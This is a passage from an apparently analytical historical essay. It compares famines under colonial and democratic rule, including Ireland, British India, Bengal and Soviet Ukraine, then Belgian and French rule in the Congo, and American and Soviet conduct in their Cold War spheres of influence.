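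Sen argues that newspapers and opposition parties expose a food crisis early, and that the government then acts because it fears losing the next election. Prevention is usually affordable, because most famines threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can give those people food or pay them to build roads. In a passage quoted in Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003), Sen says a democratic government "cannot help but make such an effort". The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found some support for this within India, where states with more newspaper readers and more competitive elections gave more disaster relief.

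Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) sorts famines since the mid-nineteenth century by regime type and finds only three in democracies. One struck Maharashtra, in western India, in 1972–73, and experts disagree about whether it raised the death rate. Another struck southern Sudan in 1988, during a civil war, after most southern districts had been unable to vote. The third killed about 1,000 people, mostly Yupik, on St Lawrence Island in Alaska in 1878–80. The researchers think this case hardly counts, because the Yupik had little contact with the rest of the United States. But the Yupik lived under American rule without a vote, which makes them outsiders in the sense used here.

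The same researchers put famines in colonies into a separate group, whoever the ruler was, so their count of three does not show how democracies treated colonial subjects. Sen did not claim otherwise, and he listed colonies among the places that had suffered famines.

Indians had newspapers, but they could not vote out a viceroy or a British cabinet. In 1892 Dadabhai Naoroji, who came from Bombay, won a seat in the House of Commons and used it to speak about Indian poverty, but the voters who elected him lived in London.

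### Why death tolls conflict

Most famine deaths are from diseases such as cholera and malaria, so researchers cannot just count the people who starved. They estimate excess deaths instead, as Blacker did for Kenya.

Estimates of a famine's death toll depend on the assumed normal death rate and on how many deaths went unrecorded. Suppose officials in a province of 10 million people record 500,000 deaths in a famine year. If the normal death rate is 40 per thousand, the famine killed 100,000 people. If it is 35, the famine killed 150,000. If officials also missed a fifth of all deaths, the true number of deaths was 625,000, and the famine killed 225,000 people at the first rate or 275,000 at the second.

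The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, keeps a list of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. In *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) call the list more a catalogue than a dataset, because its estimates come from such different methods. They see no straightforward way to compare a colonial official's rough count of lost population with a modern survey.

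The totals also depend on choices made by de Waal and colleagues. An earlier version of their list used the lowest credible estimate for each famine, and the current one uses the most credible, which raised the toll of China's famine under Mao Zedong from 25 million to 36 million. They also removed a famine in Rwanda, then under Belgian rule, because an earlier source had apparently mistaken the number of people affected for the number who died. The older list kept by Our World in Data still includes 300,000 deaths from that famine.

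The list's threshold of 100,000 deaths excludes famines among small peoples. From 1904, for example, German forces starved the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia, killing 40,000 to 80,000, more than half of them. The list also omits slow, lasting rises in the death rate, which matter a good deal in the dispute over British India.

| Famine | Ruler | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1845–52 | United Kingdom | About 1 million |
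| India, 1876–78 | Britain | 6.1–8.2 million |
| India, 1896–97 | Britain | 2.6–5.2 million |
| India, 1899–1901 | Britain | 1.0–4.4 million |
| Western Sahel, 1913–14 | Mostly France | About 125,000 |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | Britain | 2.1–3.0 million |
| Soviet Ukraine, 1932–34 | Soviet Union | 3.3–8.0 million |
| Soviet Russia and Kazakhstan, 1932–34 | Soviet Union | About 1.5 million |
| China, 1958–62 | People's Republic of China | 15–36 million |

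Most of these figures come from Our World in Data (2017), a list that its editors no longer update. De Waal and colleagues use the top figure for China. For India in 1876–78, the World Peace Foundation's *Table of Historic Famines, 1870-2024* (2025) uses 6.1 million, the bottom of the range. Where this table gives a single figure, researchers have made fewer estimates, not more certain ones. The Sahel famine also reached British-ruled northern Nigeria, so not all of those deaths occurred under French rule.

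China's famine killed the most people, but its death rate was 2 to 6 percent of the population, compared with about 12 percent in Ireland. Bengal lost 3 to 5 percent of its people and Soviet Ukraine at least 10 percent. Historians now estimate that about 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan alone and that more than a third of all Kazakhs died, the highest death rate of any people in the table.

Most of the Chinese deaths show how an autocracy could treat its own people rather than outsiders. Ukraine and Kazakhstan are closer comparisons with India, because Russia had conquered both. The Soviet government took grain from villages that were already starving, exported some of it, and in January 1933 stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food. It forced Kazakh herders to settle and took their animals. In most of the Indian famines, the rains failed and the government then gave too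 little relief. Soviet officials did more than the British to cause the hunger, and they hid it more thoroughly.

Drought also struck northern China in the late 1870s, when an autocratic emperor's government ruled the country. About 9 to 13 million people died there, more than in India. But northern China, unlike India, had no railways to bring in grain.

### Ireland

Ireland is the strongest evidence against the idea that representation would have saved colonial subjects. It was part of the United Kingdom and elected 105 of the 658 members of the House of Commons. Yet about a million people died there after disease destroyed the potato crop in 1845 and again in the following years.

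Many people died in the Irish famine even though the British public knew about it. In early 1847 the *Illustrated London News* printed drawings of starving families in County Cork, and people in Britain gave large sums to charity. Robert Peel's Conservative government had already imported American maize. Lord John Russell's Liberal government then paid people to work on roads and, in the summer of 1847, fed about three million people a day at soup kitchens. It closed the kitchens that autumn and made Irish property taxpayers pay for relief, although many of them were nearly bankrupt. The British government spent about £10 million over the whole famine, half of what it had paid to compensate slave owners in the 1830s.

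The electoral safeguard in Sen's explanation did not work in Ireland because hardly any of the starving could vote. Only about one Irish person in a hundred had the vote, and the labourers and small tenants who lived on potatoes did not. Many Irish members of Parliament were landowners. One of them, William Gregory, who sat for Dublin, proposed the rule that denied relief to anyone holding more than a quarter of an acre of land, so starving tenants had to give up their farms to get food. This suited landlords who wanted them gone. Only a handful of members of any party voted against the rule. A general election in the summer of 1847, the worst year of the famine, left Russell in office.

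The Irish famine doesn't refute Sen's claim about democracy and famine, because the United Kingdom of the 1840s was not a full democracy. Even in England, only about one man in five could vote. The famine does suggest that seats in a parliament offer little protection if the people at risk do not choose who fills them.

Famine did not always kill large numbers of people who lacked the vote. The potato disease that struck Ireland also struck the Scottish Highlands, where few people could vote either, but the Highland famine caused so few extra deaths that Our World in Data leaves it off its list. It affected far fewer people than the Irish famine, few enough that some landlords and charities could cope with much of it.

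### India before 1914

Officials in India knew how to prevent famine deaths. When the harvest failed in Bihar in 1873, Richard Temple, the official in charge of relief, imported nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma, and very few people died. Critics attacked him for spending too much. In 1877 the government sent him to southern India to cut the cost of relief, and he reduced the ration for labourers on public works to about a pound of grain a day. Millions died in that famine, and nobody in India could vote against the government's relief policy.

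From the 1880s the British government of India adopted Famine Codes, which set out how officials should recognize a famine and what relief they should give. After 1908 India had no famine on the scale of the earlier ones until 1943. Better railways and better weather may explain part of this, but the long gap suggests that an unelected administration could reduce famine deaths with fixed rules.

Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue in the journal *World Development* that counting only famine deaths misses most of the harm. They estimate that India had 50 to 165 million excess deaths between 1881 and 1920, and blame British policies that damaged Indian manufacturing and drained food and materials from the country.

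The range is so wide because it depends on what death rate is assumed to be normal. The lower estimate uses India's rate in the 1880s, and the higher one uses England's rate in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. India had about 280 million people on average in this period, so lowering the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand people a year adds about 11 million deaths over forty years. The higher estimate in effect compares India with a country that was never colonized, and most poor countries of the time would also have had many excess deaths by that standard.

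The economic historian Tirthankar Roy challenged Sullivan and Hickel on Twitter. They summarize his objections and reply in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, a post on Hickel's blog. By their account, Roy did not dispute the number of deaths. He asked why, if British rule was the cause, the famines struck the dry Deccan plateau in the south and spared the northern plains. He thought monsoon patterns explained this better. He also argued that the government learned from the famines and that the Mughal emperors before the British had done no better.

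Sullivan and Hickel answer that the north suffered too. Its death rate rose from 41.2 per thousand in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s, while the south's rose from 31.9 to 34.5. They add that the Mughals embargoed grain exports and controlled prices during droughts, whereas the British exported grain while Indians starved.

The northern figures are evidence against Roy's claim about geography, but they don't show that British policy caused the deaths. Bubonic plague reached Bombay in 1896 and killed millions, many of them in the north, and the 1918 influenza killed millions more. Poverty made both diseases deadlier, and British rule may have deepened that poverty, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate that attributes every death above a baseline to colonial policy.

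The comparison with the Mughals is no firmer. Bhambra (2025), in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*, uses a 1914 study by the British economist Alexander Loveday to argue that major famines came about every fifty years before British rule and much more often under it. But Loveday warned that mentions of famine become more frequent as historians' records improve. The Mughals also failed to prevent a disaster in western India in 1630–32 that reportedly killed at least four million people. The record supports the narrower claim that British officials had better transport than the Mughals and a working example of famine relief in Bihar, and still let millions die in 1876–78.

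### Bengal, 1943

The Bengal famine took place under a government in London that answered to an electorate of all adults, although the parties had postponed the election due in 1940 because of the war. It began after Japan conquered Burma in 1942, which cut off rice imports, and a cyclone and a plant disease damaged the winter rice crop in the west of the province. Fearing an invasion, British officials also removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, which ruined fishermen and made it harder to move food.

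Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, describes how officials put Calcutta first, which produced more than half of India's war output and had up to a million war workers. In December 1942 the authorities forcibly took rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to supply these "priority classes". Prices in Calcutta doubled in five months, and prices in parts of east Bengal later reached eight times Calcutta's pre-crisis level. Other provinces blocked exports. Bengal was due 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942, but received 44,000 in the first seven months.

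Sen argues that people starved in Bengal in 1943 mainly because labourers could no longer afford food, rather than because there was too little of it. He estimates that Bengal had only about 5 percent less rice that year than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending pushed up prices, traders and frightened households held on to stocks, and labourers' wages lagged behind. His account resembles that of British officials at the time, who blamed hoarders, but he used it to criticize the officials for letting prices run out of control.

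Ó Gráda thinks there was a real shortage. When the provincial government searched for hidden rice in June and August 1943, it found about 300,000 tons outside Calcutta, and officials described almost none of that as surplus. In July the authorities prosecuted 622 people for hoarding and profiteering, but only 43 of the cases involved rice. If traders had been holding large stocks, prices should have fallen further than they did when the traders sold them after the next harvest. Together these points make a strong case against large hoards, though none is conclusive, since searchers can miss hidden grain and government buying may have propped up prices in 1944.

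Other critics go further. The historian Mark Tauger argues that disease destroyed far more of the rice crop than the official figures show, and the economist Peter Bowbrick argues that Sen relied on unreliable statistics. Sen's approach still explains where people died. The worst harvest losses were in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, which normally had to bring in rice and could no longer get it.

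If Bengal was short of food, London's decisions matter more, because imports could have filled the gap. Ó Gráda cites a merchant and politician's estimate that Bengal lacked about a million tons. On 31 July 1943 Leo Amery, the minister for India, asked the war cabinet for shipments. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for instructions. Even this 150,000 tons would have given about 1.8 million people a pound of grain a day for six months, if it had reached them. In September the cabinet refused to divert more ships before the next harvest, although the commander of British forces in India said food mattered at least as much as munitions.

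The journalist Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) that Britain had enough ships but used them to build up its own food stocks, and that Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians shaped the decision. His defenders answer that the Allies were short of ships for the war in Europe, that Britain sent several hundred thousand tons of grain by the end of 1944, and that Churchill asked the United States for help in April 1944. Ó Gráda blames a lack of political will and thinks Churchill's attitude mattered. When Amery made a last plea for ships in November 1943, he recorded Churchill complaining about "Indians breeding like rabbits".

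Amery's diary also suggests that factors other than votes could decide who ate. He thought Churchill might be right that the starvation of "under-fed Bengalis" mattered less to the war effort than that of Greeks. Britain had eased its naval blockade in 1942 to let food reach Axis-occupied Greece. Greeks could not vote in British elections either, but they had allies in London and Washington, and many British people regarded them as fellow Europeans.

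Censorship weakened the other part of Sen's mechanism, a free press. News of the cyclone took almost two weeks to reach a senior minister in Bengal, and the authorities concealed its full scale until January 1943 to avoid helping the Japanese. The government closed some nationalist newspapers but did not ban reports of the famine. *The Statesman*, an influential English-language newspaper in Calcutta, repeated the official line for months before it published photographs of the starving in August. It complained in October that censors had until recently kept the famine from the British public.

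Bengal had an elected assembly, although most adults could not vote for it. Opposition members demanded that the province declare a famine, but the ministers could do little, because London controlled the ships and the army. Voters did not punish the ministers afterwards. H. S. Suhrawardy had been in charge of food supplies and had insisted for months that there was enough. He became the province's premier in 1946, after an election that was mostly about whether India should be divided between Hindus and Muslims.

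### When it pays to do nothing

Even governments that depend on the hungry for votes may decide not to help them. Plümper and Neumayer (2009), in *Famine Mortality and Rational Political Inactivity*, argue that a government, democratic or not, may do better politically by spending its money on things other than famine relief. They base this on selectorate theory, which explains policy by leaders' need to keep enough supporters.

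Suppose a government can spend a sum on famine relief or on a tax cut, and its leader cares only about votes. If relief would win the votes of 200,000 starving people and the tax cut would win 5 percent of the other 5 million voters, or 250,000 people, the leader will choose the tax cut. If a million voters were starving, relief would win far more votes than the tax cut. In a colony, the starving people can't vote, so relief wins no votes however many of them there are. The leader will then choose the tax cut unless there is another reason to feed them, such as war production or fear of revolt.

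Plümper and Neumayer therefore expect famine deaths in democracies, but fewer than in autocracies. They also expect fewer deaths, especially in democracies, when a famine threatens a larger share of the population or when foreign food aid is plentiful.

This fits the exceptions to Sen's claim fairly well. Alex de Waal's blog post *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) compares famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression. Few famines occurred where people could speak more freely than was usual in their region, and almost all of those struck either a state too weak to respond or a minority that the government neglected or attacked.

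### Votes held by the hungry

India is the best test of whether having the vote helps prevent famine deaths, because it stayed poor and dependent on the monsoon after independence in 1947. When drought hit Maharashtra in 1972–73, the government employed up to five million people on public works. Estimates of excess deaths range from almost none to 130,000. But independent India also had peace, more grain and foreign aid, so the vote cannot explain all of the improvement over colonial rule.

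Electing their own government did not always protect people from famine. In History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, Ó Gráda notes that 1943 was India's last major famine but not Bangladesh's. Bangladeshis elected a government in 1973, in a vote with some rigging, and in 1974 between 500,000 and 1.5 million of them died in a famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that democratic India also had a famine, in Bihar in 1966–67, although India's admirers call the episode a success. Labourers in the worst districts ate about 1,200 calories a day, and the registered death rate in 1967 was 34 percent higher than in 1968.

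Bihar's government did not declare a famine until 20 April 1967, after voters had ended the Congress party's majority in February and a new coalition had taken office. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the British War Cabinet decided how much shipping to allot to grain for India, and people in Bengal could not vote it out.

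## The Congo under King Leopold and under the Belgian parliament

In November 1908 Belgium annexed the Congo Free State, which Leopold II had ruled absolutely since 1885. Ministers who answered to an elected parliament took over his territory, his army and many of his officials. Few colonies have passed so abruptly from absolute rule to rule by a democracy, which makes the Congo the closest case to a test of what democratic control changes for people who cannot vote.

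Belgium's parliament was already involved in the Congo before it took over from Leopold in 1908. It had lent him 25 million francs in 1890, Belgian officers commanded his army there, and in 1901 parliament passed up a chance to annex the colony. Belgium was also not fully democratic when it took over. Nearly all men aged 25 or over could vote, but richer and better-educated men had two or three votes each, and women could not vote in national elections.

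### How the rubber system worked

In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared the Congo's land and any raw materials on it state property. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber, and rubber vines grew wild in the Congo's forests. Leopold gave private companies monopolies over large areas (Lowes and Montero, 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). He held a majority stake in two of the biggest, Abir and Anversoise, both in the north.

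A company would set up a post with one or two European agents, who counted the men in the surrounding villages. Each man had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax, and the villages also had to supply the post with food. The agents' pay rose with the amount of rubber they collected.

Each post had 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed men lived in the villages. The companies usually recruited these sentries from other parts of the Congo, so that they would be more willing to use violence. If a man brought too little rubber, sentries might whip him, imprison him, hold his family hostage or kill him. They also imprisoned chiefs whose villages fell short, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902. Chiefs who refused to cooperate were removed or killed. When a village resisted, the companies could call in the Force Publique, the state's army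 of African soldiers under European officers. Soldiers had to turn in a severed human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it.

As the nearest vines died, gathering rubber took longer. Men around the Abir post of Baringa spent about 10 days out of every 14 in the forest, or some 260 days a year. The Free State's own law limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, or 60 eight-hour days a year. A commission of inquiry appointed by Leopold called this a flagrant violation of the law (quoted in Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Crime of the Congo*, 1909). With the men away, villages could not tend their fields, and hunger made people more likely to die of disease.

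### How many people died

In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), the journalist Adam Hochschild made the best-known estimate, that the population fell by 10 million. He combined a 1924 census, which put the population at about 10 million, with the view of a 1919 Belgian commission and the historian Jan Vansina that it had fallen by half. He attributed the loss to hunger, disease and a falling birth rate as well as to killings by soldiers.

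Estimates of how many people the Congo lost depend almost entirely on the share of the population assumed lost. If 10 million people remained, a fall of one half means a loss of 10 million, a fall of one third means 5 million, and a fall of one tenth means 1.1 million. Nobody counted the Congolese in 1885. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley guessed at nearly 30 million by extrapolating from what he had seen along the rivers, where people lived closer together than elsewhere. Published estimates of the decline now range from about 1.2 million to 10 million.

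Demographers have mostly been sceptical of the high figures, though they do not deny that the population fell. Sanderson (2022) reviewed what colonial writers published about the Congo's population between 1885 and 1955, and found that they were far gloomier than official statements but had no reliable data to support their view. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, argues that the population fell between 1885 and 1940 mainly because disease had made many people infertile, not because so many died. Leopold's regime probably helped these diseases to spread, because its soldiers and sentries raped women and drove people from their homes.

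Hochschild's period, roughly 1880 to 1920, also includes 12 years of Belgian rule and the influenza of 1918, so some of the population loss occurred under a democracy. How much is harder to determine because Leopold had officials in Brussels burn the Free State's records for about a week in 1908.

### How Leopold lost the Congo

Edmund Morel, a clerk for a British shipping line, noticed in the late 1890s that ships brought valuable rubber from the Congo and carried back mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber and became a full-time campaigner. In 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to act, and the Foreign Office sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the Congo River to investigate.

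Casement had known the Congo in the 1880s and could see how it had changed. In his report, *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma Respecting the Administration* (1904), he wrote that the population of one town, Bolobo, had dropped from about 40,000 to 7,000 or 8,000. He recorded testimony about hostages and mutilation, but thought sleeping sickness had also caused many deaths. In March 1904 Morel founded the Congo Reform Association with Casement's encouragement. It held public meetings across Britain, showed missionaries' photographs of mutilated children, and gained a branch in the United States.

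Leopold appointed his commission of inquiry in response, apparently expecting it to clear him. Its three judges confirmed most of the accusations in 1905. According to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, Belgian politicians would not base their decision on a foreign report, so they debated the commission's findings instead of Casement's.

Parliament then bargained with Leopold for two years. He wanted to keep the profits of a huge private domain and gave up the domain only in the *Acte additionnel au traité de cession de l'État Indépendant du Congo* (1908), an addition to the treaty that handed over the colony. In return Belgium took on the Free State's debts, agreed to spend 45.5 million francs on his building projects and promised him another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices. The lower house approved the annexation by 83 votes to 54. The Congolese received no compensation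 and had no part in the decision.

### What changed after 1908

| | Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Belgian Congo, 1908–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | Rubber, food and porterage, for the state and companies | Illegal for private profit, but officials imposed crops, road work and porterage |
| Taxation | Paid in labour and rubber | Paid in money, starting in 1910 |
| Killing | Routine punishment for missing quotas | Mainly when soldiers put down revolts and protests |
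| Health | Hunger and epidemics, little medical care | Campaigns against sleeping sickness, and a clear fall in death rates by the early 1950s |
| Schooling | A few mission schools | Many primary schools, hardly any university graduates by 1960 |
| Political rights | None | None until 1957 |

The biggest improvement was the end of routine hostage-taking, mutilation and murder to collect rubber. Belgium's colonial charter of 1908 banned forcing anyone to work for private companies or individuals, and from 1910 the government reopened the colony to free trade in stages. But Théophile Wahis, Leopold's governor-general since 1900, stayed in the post until 1912.

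Taxes in money could still force people to work, because most Congolese could earn money only by working for Europeans or selling crops to them. In 1911 the government of the Belgian Congo gave the soap company Lever Brothers a concession to gather palm fruit over 750,000 hectares. The company used forced labour despite the charter. In the First World War, officials conscripted well over 200,000 porters for the campaign in East Africa. From 1917 they could make farmers spend up to 60 days a year on compulsory crops, above all cotton, and a wartime decree raised the limit to 120 days in 1942. Likaka describes how Catholic missionaries, long after Leopold's rule, tried to limit the harm that labour recruitment and porterage did to families and births.

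The Pende people in the south-west revolted in 1931, when the Depression cut the price of palm fruit from 2.5 francs to 1 franc for 30 kilograms while the government raised taxes. A man with two wives had to cut 2.5 tonnes of fruit to pay one supplementary tax, whereas 1 tonne would have been enough at the old price. Pende villagers killed a Belgian official who had come to restore order, and soldiers killed roughly 500 Pende. Like Leopold's agents, officials enforced a levy without regard to what people could bear, but they no longer routinely killed people to collect it.

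Sanderson's *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge* reconstructs death rates from the ages recorded in later population data, and shows a clear fall only in the early 1950s, more than 40 years after annexation. It also finds that sources from the time had understated death rates. Death rates were falling in most of the world by the 1950s, so we can infer little about Belgian democracy from the timing. The King Baudouin Foundation's *Dossier historique* calls the colony's schooling underdeveloped. Mission schools taught many children to read, but the first university opened only in 1954.

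No Congolese could vote until December 1957, when men in three cities took part in council elections. Belgium's parliament had by then governed the Congo for 49 years. National elections followed in May 1960, a month before independence.

### What the rubber companies left behind

Lowes and Montero tested whether the rubber concessions still affect people. In 1892, when Europeans knew little about the interior, Leopold's officials drew the borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions along the edges of river basins. Villages on either side of a border were therefore probably much alike, and they found no significant differences between them in rainfall, soil suitability, disease risk or exposure to the slave trade.

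Lowes and Montero used health surveys from 2007 and 2014 to estimate how much outcomes jump at the border:

Outcome = α + γ × Inside + f(distance to the border) + controls

*Inside* is 1 for people in a former concession and 0 for people outside. The function *f* allows outcomes to change gradually with distance, so γ measures only the jump at the border. Among people within 100 kilometres of the border, those inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than those outside, in an area where the average was about 5. Their households were about a quarter less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age.

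These estimates are imprecise. The surveys covered only 85 groups of households near the borders, and the true gap in schooling could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than two and a half years. River basins might also differ from their surroundings in ways unrelated to rubber, but most of the country's other major basins showed smaller gaps. Selective migration could explain some of the difference, though Lowes and Montero calculate that it would have to be very common to explain all of it.

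To find out why a system that lasted 14 years still mattered a century later, Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border with residents from villages on both sides. Chiefs in villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and were responsible for fewer services, such as repairing roads and schools. Lowes and Montero suggest that by replacing uncooperative chiefs, the companies created ruling families who were not accountable to their villagers. People from inside the concession were also more trusting and more willing to share income, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on each other when chiefs could not protect them. The gaps in education and income largely disappeared among the children and grandchildren of people who had moved to Gemena, so the lasting damage seems to be in the villages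 rather than in the people.

The gap suggests that half a century of Belgian rule failed to repair the damage. The study found no difference in colonial investment between the two sides of the border, so Belgium made no special effort in the places that had suffered most. The gap does not measure the effect of regime type, because both sides had the same rulers, first Leopold and then Belgium.

### Rubber prices and foreign pressure

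The rubber terror may have ended for reasons other than annexation. By 1905 companies had nearly exhausted the vines in the upper Congo basin, and two of them, Abir and Anversoise, left in 1906, two years before Belgium took over. After 1910 plantations in Southeast Asia produced so much rubber that prices collapsed. Even without annexation, Leopold would probably have had little reason to keep the system going much longer.

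Falling prices cannot explain the reforms themselves, however. Rubber was near a record price in 1910, when Belgium began replacing the rubber tax with a tax paid in money and opening up trade. The state gave up little, since so many vines were gone, but officials could no longer use the rubber tax in areas where rubber remained. The government brought back compulsion in 1917, when it wanted cotton, which suggests that officials had not given up forced labour on principle. Still, the new system had legal limits and did not depend on killing people, and an elected government may deserve some credit for that.

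Foreign critics deserve some of the credit too. Britain refused to recognize the annexation until 1913, and Morel kept his association going until then to see whether the reforms were real. So a stronger democracy with no stake in the old system watched Belgium's first five years of rule in the Congo. It is hard to tell whether Belgian ministers were responding to their own voters or to the British government.

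### The French Congo

France's elected government ran a similar system across the river. In 1899 its colonial minister copied Leopold by dividing much of the French Congo into 40 concessions and giving companies the exclusive right to exploit them for 30 years. Agents and officials took hostages, whipped villagers and forced men to work as porters. At Bangui an official locked up 58 women and 10 children to make their relatives deliver rubber. Only 21 survived. A court dismissed the case, and the administration moved the official to a more comfortable post in Brazzaville, the capital.

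The scandal broke in February 1905, when Paris newspapers reported that a colonial official had killed a prisoner with dynamite. The government sent the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza to investigate. Morel's campaign had already made "red rubber" an international issue (Coquery-Vidrovitch, *La mission Brazza 1905*, 2014), and the colonial ministry instructed Brazza to show how French methods differed from Leopold's. Brazza, who died on the way home, found that they were much the same.

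A second commission, full of officials friendly to the colony's governor, blamed a few individuals for the abuse but also criticized the companies. The foreign ministry objected even to this and blocked publication. The National Assembly voted by a large majority to keep the papers secret, and the government printed only ten copies. A French publisher released the report in 2014, according to *The Lanessan Report* (2016), a review of that edition.

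French voters learned of the abuses from a free press, but their representatives hid the details and left most of the concessions in place. The French system probably did less harm than Leopold's, perhaps because the government would not pay for it. France had only a small police force in the colony and built almost no transport there, and the concession companies together lost nearly 10 million francs between 1899 and 1904.

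Foreign pressure on France was also weaker. Britain had just settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and wanted French support against Germany, whereas it had little to lose by offending Leopold. This supports the view that outside pressure was responsible for much of the reform in the Belgian case.

Forced labour in the French colony continued for decades after the scandal. It declined for a while after officials built roads during the First World War, then returned on a large scale in the 1920s to build the railway from Brazzaville to the coast. At least 17,000 workers are thought to have died during the railway's construction. The novelist André Gide travelled through the region in 1925, when rubber prices had recovered, and found a concession company still having men punished for bringing in too little rubber.

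## American and Soviet conduct in their spheres of influence

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each dominated a sphere of influence, a group of formally independent states whose choices a great power limits. Only the United States was a democracy, but the two countries acted in the same decades and with similar weapons, so the comparison avoids the problem of comparing empires from different centuries.

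Five measures cover most of what mattered to people in these countries: killing by the superpower's own forces, killing by its client governments, whether a country could leave the sphere, whether wealth flowed in or out, and whether people could choose and criticize their own government.

### Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union annexed some of the territory it conquered and ruled the rest through communist governments. The worst killing took place in the annexed areas, where guerrillas resisted Soviet rule. By the Soviet leadership's own figures, its forces killed about 153,000 people in western Ukraine between 1944 and 1952 and deported about 203,000. In March 1949 they deported around 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mostly women and children. At the end of the war, the Soviet Union also took some 270,000 German civilians from Eastern Europe and eastern Germany for forced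 labour, and about 66,000 of them died.

Soviet officials shipped whole factories home, mostly from their zone of Germany. The economist Paul Marer estimated that Eastern Europe lost about $14 billion to the Soviet Union in the first decade after the war. Western Europe received roughly the same amount from the United States under the Marshall Plan, the aid programme that began in 1948.

Wartime losses explain part of this difference. Johnson estimates in *East and West, or "Yalta Europe"* that there were about 75 Soviet combat deaths for each American killed in the Atlantic theatre. Even an elected Soviet government might have demanded reparations, as France did.

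By the 1970s wealth was probably flowing the other way, from the Soviet Union to its allies, because Moscow sold them cheap oil and accepted poor manufactured goods in return. The political scientist Valerie Bunce, in *Empire Strikes Back*, traces the change partly to the mid-1950s, when East European governments came under pressure to raise consumption while keeping economic growth fast. By then Soviet leaders had seen workers revolt in East Germany.

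Leaving the bloc was dangerous for any country within easy reach of the Soviet army. On 1 November 1956 Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet troops attacked three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died, some 200,000 fled, and the government Moscow installed hanged Nagy in 1958.

Czechoslovakia's communist leaders ended censorship in 1968 but promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet and allied troops invaded anyway that August, and about 140 civilians died. According to Kusin's *Eastern Europe in the 1970s*, Moscow then proclaimed a doctrine of "limited sovereignty" and kept troops in four countries, partly to police them.

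The Soviet Union tolerated some independence at the edges of its sphere. Yugoslavia broke away in 1948 and Albania in the 1960s, and Finland kept its elected parliament by avoiding any challenge to Soviet foreign policy. But no country inside the bloc held a free national election between the late 1940s and 1989.

### Western Europe and Japan

The United States treated Western Europe better than the Soviet Union treated Eastern Europe. It sent aid, and its soldiers did not fire on people who wanted them to leave. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the joint military command of NATO, the American-led alliance, and told American troops to go. They left within about a year.

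The United States interfered in Western Europe's politics, for example by secretly paying Italian parties. It also accepted dictatorships there when they were useful. Portugal was a founding member of NATO under Salazar, and the United States kept working with the Greek officers who seized power in 1967.

Japan is a more surprising case, because American bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of its civilians in 1945. During the occupation from 1945 to 1952, American officials drafted a democratic constitution, broke up large estates and oversaw the first national election in which Japanese women could vote. They also censored newspapers, and the United States ruled Okinawa until 1972, against the wishes of many people there. Still, Japan's elected governments ran the country after 1952, and it became one of the world's richest.

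### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The two superpowers look much more alike in the wars they fought in poor countries. American troops fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973 to stop communists from taking over the South. American aircraft dropped about twice as many tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as all the Allies had dropped in the Second World War. Commanders declared "free-fire zones", where soldiers could treat anyone as an enemy. In March 1968 soldiers from one company murdered between 347 and 504 villagers at My Lai. A court convicted only one soldier, Lieutenant William Calley, who served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

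Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, killed the communist president, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with a rival. Over the next nine years they bombed villages and destroyed crops and irrigation to deprive guerrillas of food. More than five million Afghans, over a third of the population, fled the country.

Neither the Vietnam War nor the Soviet war in Afghanistan has a reliable death toll. In 1995 the sociologist Charles Hirschman and colleagues used a survey of Vietnamese families to estimate about one million deaths from 1965 to 1975. A 2008 estimate, based on a different survey and covering a longer period, was 3.8 million. For Afghanistan, the demographer Noor Ahmad Khalidi estimated almost 900,000 deaths and Marek Sliwinski about 1.25 million. These figures include people killed by the superpowers' opponents. They amount to 3 to 10 percent of the population for Vietnam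 and 7 to 9 percent for Afghanistan, so we cannot tell from them which superpower's war was deadlier for the people living there.

### Killing by client governments

In October 1965 Indonesia's army blamed the country's communist party for the murder of six generals. Over the next few months soldiers and militias killed between 500,000 and one million people, most of whom had no part in the murders. The United States had trained Indonesian officers for years and wanted the party gone. An official at the American embassy gave the army lists of several thousand party members. The embassy also gave money to an anti-communist group while it was reporting the massacres to Washington.

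The army had its own reasons to destroy the party and could probably have found its members without the lists. American officials encouraged the mass killing and made no serious attempt to stop it, though they had not started it.

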